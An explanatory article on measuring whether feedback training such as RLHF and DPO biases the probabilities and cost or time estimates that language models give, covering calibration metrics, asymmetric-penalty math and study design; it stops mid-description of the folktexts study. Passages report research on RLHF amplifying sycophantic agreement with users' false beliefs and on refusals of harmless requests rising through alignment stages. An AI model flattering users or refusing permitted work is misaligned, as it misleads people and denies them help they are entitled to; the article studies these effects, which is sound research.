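# Measuring whether feedback training biases the numbers language models give

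## What it means for training to bias an estimate

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate things such as the chance that a treatment fails, the price of a new roof, or how many weeks a piece of software will take to build. Developers train these models partly on judgments of their answers, but the judges seldom know the true number. Training may therefore push estimates toward numbers that draw little criticism, whether or not they are right.

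Suppose a model says that a software project will take 8 weeks, and it takes 12. That miss alone doesn't show whether the model is biased. Perhaps two engineers fell ill, or the client changed the brief in week five. Even a forecaster who gave the right odds to every possible finishing date would sometimes miss by this much. But if the model's estimates for 200 unrelated projects averaged two thirds of the real length, luck would be a poor explanation, because it varies from project to project and would tend to average out.

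*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found such a pattern when it asked models from four families how long they themselves would need for a task. Across 68 tasks, the predictions were four to seven times too long, typically minutes for work that took seconds. Training on feedback could explain such a consistent error, but it is probably not the best explanation here, since the text that models learn from mostly records how long tasks take people.

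### Where in training someone judges an answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across trillions of them. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from roughly 13,000 examples written by human annotators. In preference training, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference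 optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the comparisons. Another AI system can also replace the annotators.

During preference training, someone judges an answer without knowing the true number. A rater may compare "about 8 weeks" with "about 14 weeks" for a project months before it ends. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on this delay, observes that known schemes for training consultancy chatbots collect the user's satisfaction immediately and ignore how the advice turned out. Raters may also lack expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports comparisons that people outside the relevant field could not easily decide. Such raters can still judge whether the reasoning sounds careful and the figure seems reasonable, and those impressions become the training signal.

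Other reinforcement learning can avoid the gap. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with reinforcement learning only on prompts whose answers a program can check, so no rater's opinion entered that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mixture of program-checked rewards and scores from an AI judge. No program can check an estimate for a project that is still running, so developers would have to use a judge for such a question or train on old questions with known outcomes. The order of stages also varies, so comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning is a different comparison for different models. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models that went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and then through a last stage that aligned them with a written charter.

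### Error with a direction and error without one

The signed error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value. An estimate of 8 weeks for a project that takes 12 has a signed error of −4 weeks. For durations and costs, the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value is often more useful. Here it is ln(8/12), about −0.41, and it would be the same for a project estimated at 80 weeks that took 120, so long projects do not outweigh short ones. Directional bias is an average signed error that does not shrink toward zero as more questions and samples are added. Noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. A model that answers 6 weeks, then 11, then 7 is noisy, and averaging its answers removes that part of the error.

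A single event either happens or does not, so a forecast of 30% can only be judged over a group of questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In the table below, five invented forecasters answer a large set of questions. The event has a 30% chance of happening in half of the questions and a 70% chance in the other half.

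| Forecaster | States, where the true chance is 30% | States, where the true chance is 70% | Average signed error (points) | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Too high | 40% | 80% | +10 | 10 |
| Too low | 20% | 60% | −10 | 10 |
| Overconfident | 20% | 80% | 0 | 10 |
| Noisy | 20% or 40%, at random | 60% or 80%, at random | 0 | 10 |

The last column holds the most common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard method, which sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In symbols, ECE = Σ (n/N) · |f − p|, where a bin holds n of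 the N forecasts, f is the frequency of the event in it and p is the average stated probability. Because the gaps are absolute, a forecaster who is always 10 points too high gets the same ECE as one who is always 10 points too low. As Cho and Koshiyama (2026) write in *OptimismBench*, a model with an ECE of 5 "could be uniformly optimistic, pessimistic, or neither". A low ECE also doesn't prove skill, since someone who answered 50% to every question in the table would score zero.

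Overconfidence, in the sense used here, means probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which is a different fault from probabilities that are all too high. The overconfident forecaster in the table gives estimates that are too low for unlikely events and too high for likely ones, so the signed errors cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, relative to 50%. The split is useful, but it would not distinguish a forecaster whose estimates are all too high from one whose estimates are all too low, since each is overconfident on half of the questions and underconfident on the other half. The literature also uses the word in a second sense, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, which is a signed error in a model's estimates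 of its own correctness.

An estimate can have large errors but little bias. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well one can predict what models will do, a method based on the average behavior across models missed the true rates by 0.18 on average, but its average signed error was −0.01. Bias can also be substantial even when it accounts for a small share of the squared error. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) compares model forecasts with prediction markets and attributes only 2 to 9% of the mean squared error to squared bias. If the root-mean-square error were 30 points, those shares would correspond to biases of about 4 and 9 points.

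Training can change bias, information and noise separately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with different scoring formulas as the reward, and splits each model's gain over the untrained base model into less bias, more relevant information and less noise. Rewarding the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, gave the largest estimated gain in information. A formula from another family reduced bias the most, and two others added noise that offset some of their gains. A model's overall score can therefore improve after training while its bias stays the same.

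### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Training biases the model's estimates" combines three claims: that the estimates are biased, that post-training changed them, and that a preference for less-criticized answers caused the change. Either of the first two can be true without the other, and even if both are true, much more is needed to establish the third.

Showing that estimates are biased requires many questions with known answers and an average signed error that ordinary statistical tests find too large to be chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, which is good evidence of a directional bias on that kind of question. The study doesn't show where the bias came from,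 because it compared each model's estimates with its actual results and not with the estimates of an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the same model from partway through training).

A model's estimates can easily be skewed before any feedback training. *FrontierFinance* (2026), which presents a benchmark of financial work, reports that a finance professional estimated that its tasks would take 12.5 hours on average and that analysts then took more than 18. Part of the gap came from extra requirements that the analysts had to follow, but the professional had also assumed smooth, familiar work. A base model trained on many estimates like this could also give low ones.

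The training shift is the tuned model's estimate minus an earlier checkpoint's estimate on the same question, and it measures how much post-training changed the estimate. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions using inverted pairs, which ask separately for the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not. The two answers should add up to 100. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the sum was on average 16.1 points too high in the base version and 0.1 too low in the chat version, so post-training changed the estimates substantially and removed nearly all of the average error in their sum. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the sum went from 3.1 points too low to 12.2 too high, although only about 60% of the base model's answers were in a usable form. The sums show whether two answers are consistent, but not which answer is wrong when they are inconsistent, or whether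 a consistent pair is right.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing such comparisons, but they mostly do not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families.

The causal claim needs the most evidence. Post-training combines SFT, preference training and other reinforcement learning, so a difference between a base model and a finished assistant can't be attributed to any one of them. A shift that appears exactly at the preference stage is better evidence, but other things change at that stage too. In the larger *Apertus 1.5* model, DPO lengthened the average chat answer from 253 to 495 tokens (word fragments). A longer answer has room to list more things that might go wrong, and the estimate might rise with the list even if no rater cared about the number. So one also has to show that raters or reward models score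 one figure above another when the rest of the answer stays the same. The best evidence would be an experiment that changes only the feedback and finds that the estimates shift accordingly. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness, and that this explains the opposite shifts, but they present this as a hypothesis and it has not been confirmed.

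Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used the design that the causal claim requires, but to study how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The analysis separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, from the criterion, a general lean toward one answer. These correspond to information and bias in an estimate. Post-training lowered sensitivity on average. In two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change arose during SFT, before preference training. Laubrock then trained models on data that were identical except for 2,000 added news examples with correct labels. The additions improved judgments of newspaper and textbook passages, but they reversed judgments of chat messages, so that the models ranked human and AI texts the wrong way round. A small training signal can evidently set the direction of a judgment, even on material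 where that direction is wrong. The study involved no preference training and no estimates of time, cost or risk, so it supports the causal claim only by analogy. Its SFT result also raises a serious alternative explanation, that SFT rather than preference training biases estimates.

### An estimate is not a recommendation

A model that urges caution may still state an accurate probability. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) use the example of a student who might drop out. Unneeded support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then leaves costs 1,000. If the probability of dropping out is p, offering support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × 1,000. The two are equal at p = 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%. At a 10% risk, the right advice is to offer support, so a model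 can give that advice while estimating that the student will probably stay.

A stated number can also depend on attitude to risk. Someone who dreads missing a deadline will promise a client week 14 while expecting to finish in week 10, and a model might do the same if the question doesn't specify which date to give. Preference training could also make advice more cautious without changing the underlying probabilities. In *Apertus 1.5*, refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose sharply through the alignment stages. This change in behavior is not, on its own, evidence that the models came to rate any risk higher.

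In one experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model's choices changed much more than its stated estimates. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model would succeed at half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned down far more contracts, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the ideal rate. Its stated chance of success fell much less and stayed too high. The model had become more averse to risk, which researchers who recorded only its choices would have mistaken for a corrected estimate.

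The stakes described in a prompt can also change the probability a model states. Yamin and colleagues found that mentioning costs and payoffs moved the stated probabilities of six small models by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for sampling noise, when the models answered without written reasoning. Stronger models seem better at keeping their estimates separate from the stakes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, and the strongest model they examined in detail acted close to the thresholds that the payoffs implied. The wording matters more for weaker models, and Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability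 in a separate conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs.

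## How uneven penalties would move a number

A preference for less-criticized answers could explain almost any error after the fact. Testing the idea requires predicting which way estimates should move and on which questions they should move most. Two calculations help with these predictions. One finds the number that would earn a forecaster the least criticism, and the other tracks how reward training changes a model's answers.

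### The number that draws the least criticism

Forecast errors often do more harm in one direction than in the other. Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, describe this problem at call centers, where forecasting too many calls leads to overstaffing and needless cost, and forecasting too few leads to poor service.

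Suppose a builder expects a job to take around 10 weeks, and clients complain three times as much about each week of underestimate as about each week of overestimate. Adding a day to the quote adds one unit of complaint if the job turns out shorter than the quote, and removes three if it turns out longer. Adding days therefore reduces the expected complaints until the job is three times as likely to come in under the quote as over it, which happens at the 75th percentile of the builder's own expectations. In general, if the penalty per unit is a for underestimates and b for overestimates, the best report is the a/(a + b) quantile, the value that the true figure has a probability of a/(a + b) of falling below. Gneiting (2009) sets out this classical result, along with the best reports for many other penalties, in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*.

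Jobs can overrun by more than they can finish early, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a normal curve, reasonably describes the builder's expectations. With a median of 10 weeks and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the 75th percentile is 10 × exp(0.674 × 0.5), or about 14 weeks. If clients complained three times as much about overestimates, the best quote would be the 25th percentile, about 7 weeks, even though the builder's beliefs about the job would be the same.

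The best bias grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, calculated how fast it grows under two kinds of penalty when expectations are normally distributed. If penalties grow in proportion to the error, the best bias is a fixed number of SDs (0.67 at a ratio of three to one), so doubling the SD doubles the bias. If the penalty grows roughly exponentially for errors in one direction and linearly for errors in the other, the best bias is proportional to the variance, the square of the SD, so doubling the SD quadruples the bias. A fixed safety margin is a poor substitute for either rule, and on unusually predictable cases it can do worse than no margin.

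Penalties can also be uneven without looking unfair. Percentage error is an example, because an estimate of a duration that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the true value, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. For the builder's job, the quote with the smallest expected percentage error is 7.8 weeks. In Gneiting's simulation of an asset price, a forecaster who knew exactly how the price was generated had a far larger average percentage error than a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day.

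A vague question can produce an apparent bias even without a penalty. People who are asked only for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median or some other quantile. The builder's median is 10 weeks and the mean is 11.3, so two honest forecasters who share the builder's beliefs could give answers that differ by 13%.

For a probability, the usual penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that raters weight this penalty three times as heavily when the event happens, because they resent not having been warned. If the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected penalty is 3p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Setting its derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = 3 × p/(1 − p), so the best report triples the odds. On the log-odds scale, where the value is ln(p/(1 − p)), every report moves up by the same amount,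 ln 3 or about 1.1. In percentage points the moves look very different:

| True chance | Best report at a ratio of 3 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | +1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | +15 |
| 50% | 75% | +25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | +6.4 |

The constant shift in log-odds depends on the penalty being proportional to the square of the gap. If the penalty were proportional to the gap itself, the expected penalty for an event with a 10% chance would be 0.3(1 − q) + 0.9q, which is smallest at q = 0. The best report would then be 0%, even though raters penalize a gap three times as heavily when the event happens. Real raters probably follow neither formula, so the constant shift is only a benchmark.

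### How reward training shifts a distribution of answers

A language model starts with a range of possible answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, without the model calculating a best report. The standard objective in RLHF is the average reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers, where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y and π(y) is the new model's probability. A large β keeps the new model close to the starting one.

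One can find the best distribution by asking when it stops paying to move a little probability from one answer to another. Moving probability toward an answer gains its reward r(y), but the drift penalty rises with ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). No move helps once r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short formal derivation. DPO fits a model of the same form. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. On that reading, the reward has the effect of evidence whether or not it has anything to do with the truth.

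Suppose the starting model's answers about a project follow a normal curve with a mean of 12 weeks and an SD of 4, and that the reward changes by k for each additional week. Multiplying this curve by exp(kx/β) gives another normal curve with the same SD and a mean shifted by k times the variance divided by β. If k/β = −0.25, the mean moves by −0.25 × 16 = −4, to 8 weeks. With an SD of 1, the same reward would move the mean by only a quarter of a week. For costs and durations, it is often better to apply the formula to the logarithm of the number, and it then predicts a proportional change.

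A mild preference among raters can produce such a slope. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that if raters prefer one answer to another with probability P, the gap in reward is ln(P/(1 − P)). If raters choose "about 8 weeks" over "about 14 weeks" 60% of the time, with the rest of the answer unchanged, the gap is about 0.41, so the reward falls by about 0.07 for each added week. With β at 0.27, k/β is about −0.25.

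A reward can also peak at a favored value, perhaps because raters find 6 weeks a sensible length for a project of this kind. Let r(x)/β = −(x − 6)²/32, which pulls answers toward 6 exactly as strongly as the starting distribution holds them near 12. The new distribution has its mean halfway between, at 9 weeks, and its SD falls from 4 to 2.8, so the answers look steadier even though they have become biased. If projects like this really take 12 weeks, the root-mean-square error hardly changes, from 4.0 to 4.1 weeks. But averaging many answers would remove nearly all of the starting model's error, while the tuned model's average would still be 3 weeks too low.

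However, training can narrow the answers without introducing a bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favor responses to which base models assign high probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward is simply higher for more typical answers, the formula can reduce the SD to 2.8 without moving the mean.

| Starting mean and SD (weeks) | What the reward favors | New mean | New SD |
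|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | Lower numbers, k/β = −0.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 and 1 | Lower numbers, k/β = −0.25 | 11.75 | 1 |
| 12 and 4 | Numbers near 6 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 12 and 4 | Typical answers | 12 | 2.8 |

The last row holds only for symmetric distributions. The most typical value of a right-skewed quantity is below its median, so a preference for typical answers would also lower the estimates. A reward of the same strength moves the median of the builder's lognormal distribution from 10 weeks to 8.8, even though no rater has a view on whether jobs should be short.

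Evidence from real models also suggests that steadiness is a poor indicator of accuracy. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. They also asked each released checkpoint of the OLMo-2 model to sample from several specified distributions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the requested and actual distributions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The gap also widened in a Mistral model whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, so preference training can't be the only cause. The loss of variety isn't universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models vary too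 much on some datasets.

The drift penalty limits the narrowing. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that the diversity of a model's outputs keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it. This fits the formula, in which all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer as β approaches zero.

### Patterns that the calculation predicts

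If the reward favors higher or lower numbers, training should shift answers more on questions where the earlier checkpoint was less certain. If that checkpoint's answers had an SD of 4 weeks on one group of questions and 1 week on another, a reward linear in the number would produce a shift 16 times as large on the first group. A model that behaved like Christoffersen and Diebold's forecaster under proportional penalties would shift 4 times as much on the first group, and a model that had learned to add two weeks to every answer would shift equally on both. Plotting the shift against the earlier SD could therefore rule out some explanations, although any training that teaches a model new facts would probably also change its least certain answers most.

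Spread here means variation among the checkpoint's own answers, which can differ from the uncertainty the model states. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with odds of 70 to 30, and it chose the first in all 200 calls. It gave the odds correctly when asked to describe the distribution. A model could likewise describe a project's length as very uncertain and still answer "12 weeks" every time, which would leave few other answers for training to reinforce. A study should record both the spread of the answers and the stated uncertainty, and predict the shift from the spread.

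Uneven penalties should shift probabilities by a roughly constant amount in log-odds. The shift is exactly constant when the model answers only yes or no and the reward for saying yes is higher or lower by the same amount on every question, because training then multiplies the odds of a yes by a constant. For stated percentages the prediction is less exact, since the size of the shift again depends on how much the answers varied before training. A model that added 15 points to every probability would not fit the prediction, nor would one that raised low probabilities and lowered high ones, as training would do if it were correcting overconfidence.

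The shift should be small when the prompt states the answer. If the prompt reports that the builder finished in 12 weeks and then asks how long the job took, nearly all of the starting model's answers will be 12, so training has almost no other answers to reinforce. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition for a model's agreement with false beliefs, and find that the effect vanishes where the starting model is confident. Prompts that state the answer are therefore a useful control. If a tuned model still answers 9, it has a problem with reading or reporting facts, which researchers shouldn't count as a shift in judgment under uncertainty.

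Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward predicts the direction of change. They used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it, and sorted the questions by which kind scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the difference in average reward determines the direction. But they selected among finished answers instead of training the model, and they measured agreement with the user, so the result doesn't show that a stated number would move in the same way.

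In their analysis, the average gap in reward between low and high numbers determines the direction of the shift only when the push from the reward is weak. Suppose a model is equally likely to call a risk low or high. Every low estimate scores 1. High estimates score 0 nine times in ten, but score 5 when the warning is exceptionally well argued, so they average 0.5. With β = 10, a weak push, the formula makes low estimates more common. With β = 1, a strong push, it favors the rare excellent warnings so heavily that high estimates become more common, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. A study that measures only the average reward for high and low numbers could therefore predict the wrong direction for a heavily trained model.

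### Why the direction has to be predicted in advance

Training could lower estimates of risk, cost and time if raters prefer reassuring numbers, or raise them if raters prefer cautious ones. A parent who asks whether a child's fever is dangerous may find a high probability alarming, but a rater with medical training may consider a low one reckless. Someone who asks about a new restaurant's chance of survival may resent an answer of 20%, while a rater who has read about failed restaurants might mark down anything higher. A short estimate for a software project pleases a client but looks naive to an engineer.

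Raters may also dislike hedging. If they find an answer of 50% evasive, training should make the model overconfident, without necessarily moving its estimates up or down on average.

How unevenly human forecasters weigh overestimates and underestimates seems to depend on the subject. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, estimated these weights from the errors of professional economic forecasters. The weights were close to equal for economic output and prices, but the forecasters seemed to treat overestimates of consumption and investment as worse than underestimates. If one group of experts weighs errors this differently across economic quantities, we shouldn't expect a rater's preference about project lengths to carry over to the chance of a side effect.

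Estimates of this kind are inferred from the errors themselves, so they are a poor substitute for a prediction. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) describes how researchers took overly high forecasts of economic growth as a sign that policymakers fear underprediction more. That may be right, but if the forecasts had been too low, the same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion. The suspicion about language models has the same weakness. If lower risk estimates are taken to show that raters dislike alarm, and higher ones that they dislike understated danger, no result can count against the suspicion.

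An uneven penalty can also come from a scoring formula rather than a person. Forecasters often use formulas that are "proper", which means that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that many of these formulas still penalize mistakes unevenly. On forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, the logarithmic score gave a better result to a forecast shifted down by one unit than to one shifted up by the same amount. Pretraining and SFT also use a logarithmic score, though they apply it to words rather than forecasts of quantities. So a tendency toward low numbers could conceivably come from the training formula, even if no rater prefers low numbers.

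The remedy is to record, before collecting the estimates, whether they should rise or fall for each kind of question. One way to make these predictions is to have raters compare answers that differ only in the number, on questions that the study won't use again. With eight kinds of question, guessing would get every direction right only once in 256 attempts, provided the eight are independent. They may well not be, because a model that gives higher numbers in general after training would confirm every prediction of an increase, so it is better to include some kinds of question where estimates should rise and others where they should fall.

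### Where the calculation is idealized

The formula describes the best possible result of training, which real training only approximates. Fan notes that many practical algorithms optimize substitutes for the objective. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and a training process that can adjust the distribution of answers separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a shift learned on questions with uncertain answers can also appear on questions the network already answered with little uncertainty. This would weaken two of the predicted patterns, the link with earlier uncertainty and the absence of a shift when the prompt states the answer, even if the raters' preferences originally caused the shift.

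Some methods have a different optimum. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model, generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the SD of the group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its optimum does not follow the exponential formula. In groups of two, it matters which answer scores higher, but not by how much. If answers differed only in the number, a small penalty on high estimates would therefore have as much effect as a large one. Higher-scoring answers still gain probability relative to lower-scoring ones, so the predicted direction of the shift is more reliable than its predicted size.

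Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that raters notice the number at all. A page of advice about replacing a roof contains much besides the price, and a rater may choose the answer with the clearer layout. Suppose that only one in five raters notices the estimate, that those who do prefer the shorter one 60% of the time, as before, and that the rest split evenly. The overall preference for the shorter estimate falls to 52%, the reward gap to about a fifth of its former size, and the predicted shift from 4 weeks to 0.8. A study would need far more questions to detect a shift that small.

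Feedback training can change a number even if raters ignore it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training pushes only weakly toward higher reward, the average of any feature of the answers changes by approximately its covariance with the reward under the starting model, divided by β in the notation used here. The covariance doesn't depend on why the two are related, so if longer answers tend to give later completion dates, raters who reward thoroughness will lengthen the estimates even if they never compare two dates.

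## Choosing questions and getting comparable estimates

Training may shift an estimate by only a few points or a fraction of a week, and poorly chosen questions or prompts can produce an apparent shift just as large. To detect a real shift, a researcher needs questions whose answers the model has not seen, and must prompt the base model and the tuned model in ways that make their estimates comparable.

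### Events after the training cutoff

Events that happen after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, are an obvious source of questions. If a model has read about the outcome, it will seem less biased than it is. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model this kind of leak as a pull toward the outcome. The forecast becomes (1 − w)F + wY, where F is the forecast without the leak, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the strength of the leak. Subtracting Y shows that the leak multiplies the signed error by 1 − w. At w = 0.5, a model whose estimates are 10 points too low would seem only 5 points too low.

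Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't reveal leaks reliably. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did better, relative to a human crowd, on the earlier of these questions, probably because models know more about the period close to their cutoff.

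The stated cutoff can also be wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend the release date as a safer limit. They note that developers sometimes collect preference data after the pretraining cutoff. The tuned model might then know about events that the base model has never seen, so a comparison of the two should use questions from after the tuned model's release.

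Following this rule takes time, and a researcher who avoids the wait by using events that have already resolved can introduce a new bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 who kept every resolved question would include this one only because the answer was no, since a yes could not have come before 2026. Researchers can avoid this bias by using a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer was known earlier. Questions written afterwards from news reports have the opposite bias, toward yes answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened, so even a forecaster who knew the true odds would appear to give estimates that are too low.

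The questions can also be concentrated in one subject. Half of the 6,402 questions in the version of the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues describe came from a database of armed conflicts. Raters' preferences probably differ between subjects, so a bias found on those questions would be weak evidence of a bias in estimates about home repairs.

### Quantities that someone has already recorded

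Questions about recorded quantities can be scored without a wait, but they are useful only if the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) filtered large datasets by randomly chosen conditions and asked models for the resulting averages, such as the mean weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Probably nobody has published that number, but a model that knows something about diabetes can reason toward it. The benchmark contains 178 quantities from health, pay and company finance, and the models gave a probability distribution for each. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of these distributions, so the models tended to overestimate. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the overestimation.

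An average over a group doesn't reflect the luck that can delay a single project, and the recorded average is uncertain when the group is small. Mistakes about units can also hide any bias. Renda and colleagues excluded one small Llama model from most of their analysis because it misread the units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models' errors. For costs and durations, a study could use records of finished projects that attracted no publicity, such as a city's repair contracts.

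### Good outcomes, bad outcomes and known odds

A study needs questions about both good and bad outcomes on similar subjects, such as the chance that a restaurant opens a second branch within a year and the chance that it closes. Otherwise, a model that had learned to give higher numbers to everything would look alarmist if all the questions concerned bad outcomes, or optimistic if they all concerned good ones. Inverted pairs provide the same check for a single event by asking for both the chance that it happens and the chance that it doesn't.

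The questions should also balance likely and unlikely events. The overconfident forecaster described earlier had an average signed error of zero only because likely and unlikely events were equally common. If four fifths of the questions had a true chance of 30%, the average would be −6 points, and overconfidence alone would look like a tendency to reassure. Most disasters are rare, so a realistic list of risks would have this imbalance. A balanced set's average error doesn't describe the questions people ask, but a researcher who knows how common each kind is can reweight the results.

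Controls that state the answer work for probabilities too. Suppose a prompt reports that 30 of 100 bridges needed repairs in their first decade, and asks for the chance that a bridge drawn at random from the 100 was among them. The answer is 30%, whatever the model has learned about bridges. In a related test, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, with likelihoods from 5% to 95%, and asked for a matching phrase such as "unlikely" or "very likely". The same numbers appeared in scenarios about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights, and the scenario alone could affect how well the phrases matched the numbers. When the prompt stated the likelihood instead of listing 100 samples to estimate it from, the scenario mattered less, but the phrases were still miscalibrated.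 Evidently, a model can misreport a number it has just been given. Control questions detect this and can't leak, but they don't test judgment, so they can only supplement the real questions.

### Two ways to read a probability

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for a number, such as "30%". The researcher can instead offer the answers as A (yes) and B (no) and look up the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters as its next token. The estimate is P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)). Models often favor one letter or position, so it is best to ask with the answers in both orders and average the results. This method requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

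The two readings can differ even in a model that works perfectly. If an event has a 70% chance, a model trained to give correct answers does best by choosing yes every time, so the probability of the letter A should approach 100%, but the right number to write is still 70%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this argument and calls it unsurprising that papers treating output probabilities as confidence find that tuning hurts calibration. Post-training could therefore push token probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing the model's estimate of the event.

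*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a hybrid method. The model's answer starts with "0.", and the method averages over the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. This gives roughly the mean of the numbers the model might write, without repeated sampling.

### The folktexts study

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that how an estimate is read from a model can reverse a conclusion. It introduced folktexts, a software package that turns records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census survey, into questions about individuals. In one task, the model receives facts such as a person's age, sex and occupation, and predicts whether the person earned more than $50,000 in the past year. Four other tasks cover employment, public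 health insurance, moving to a new address, and travel time to work. People with the same description earn different amounts, so a good forecaster should often be unsure.

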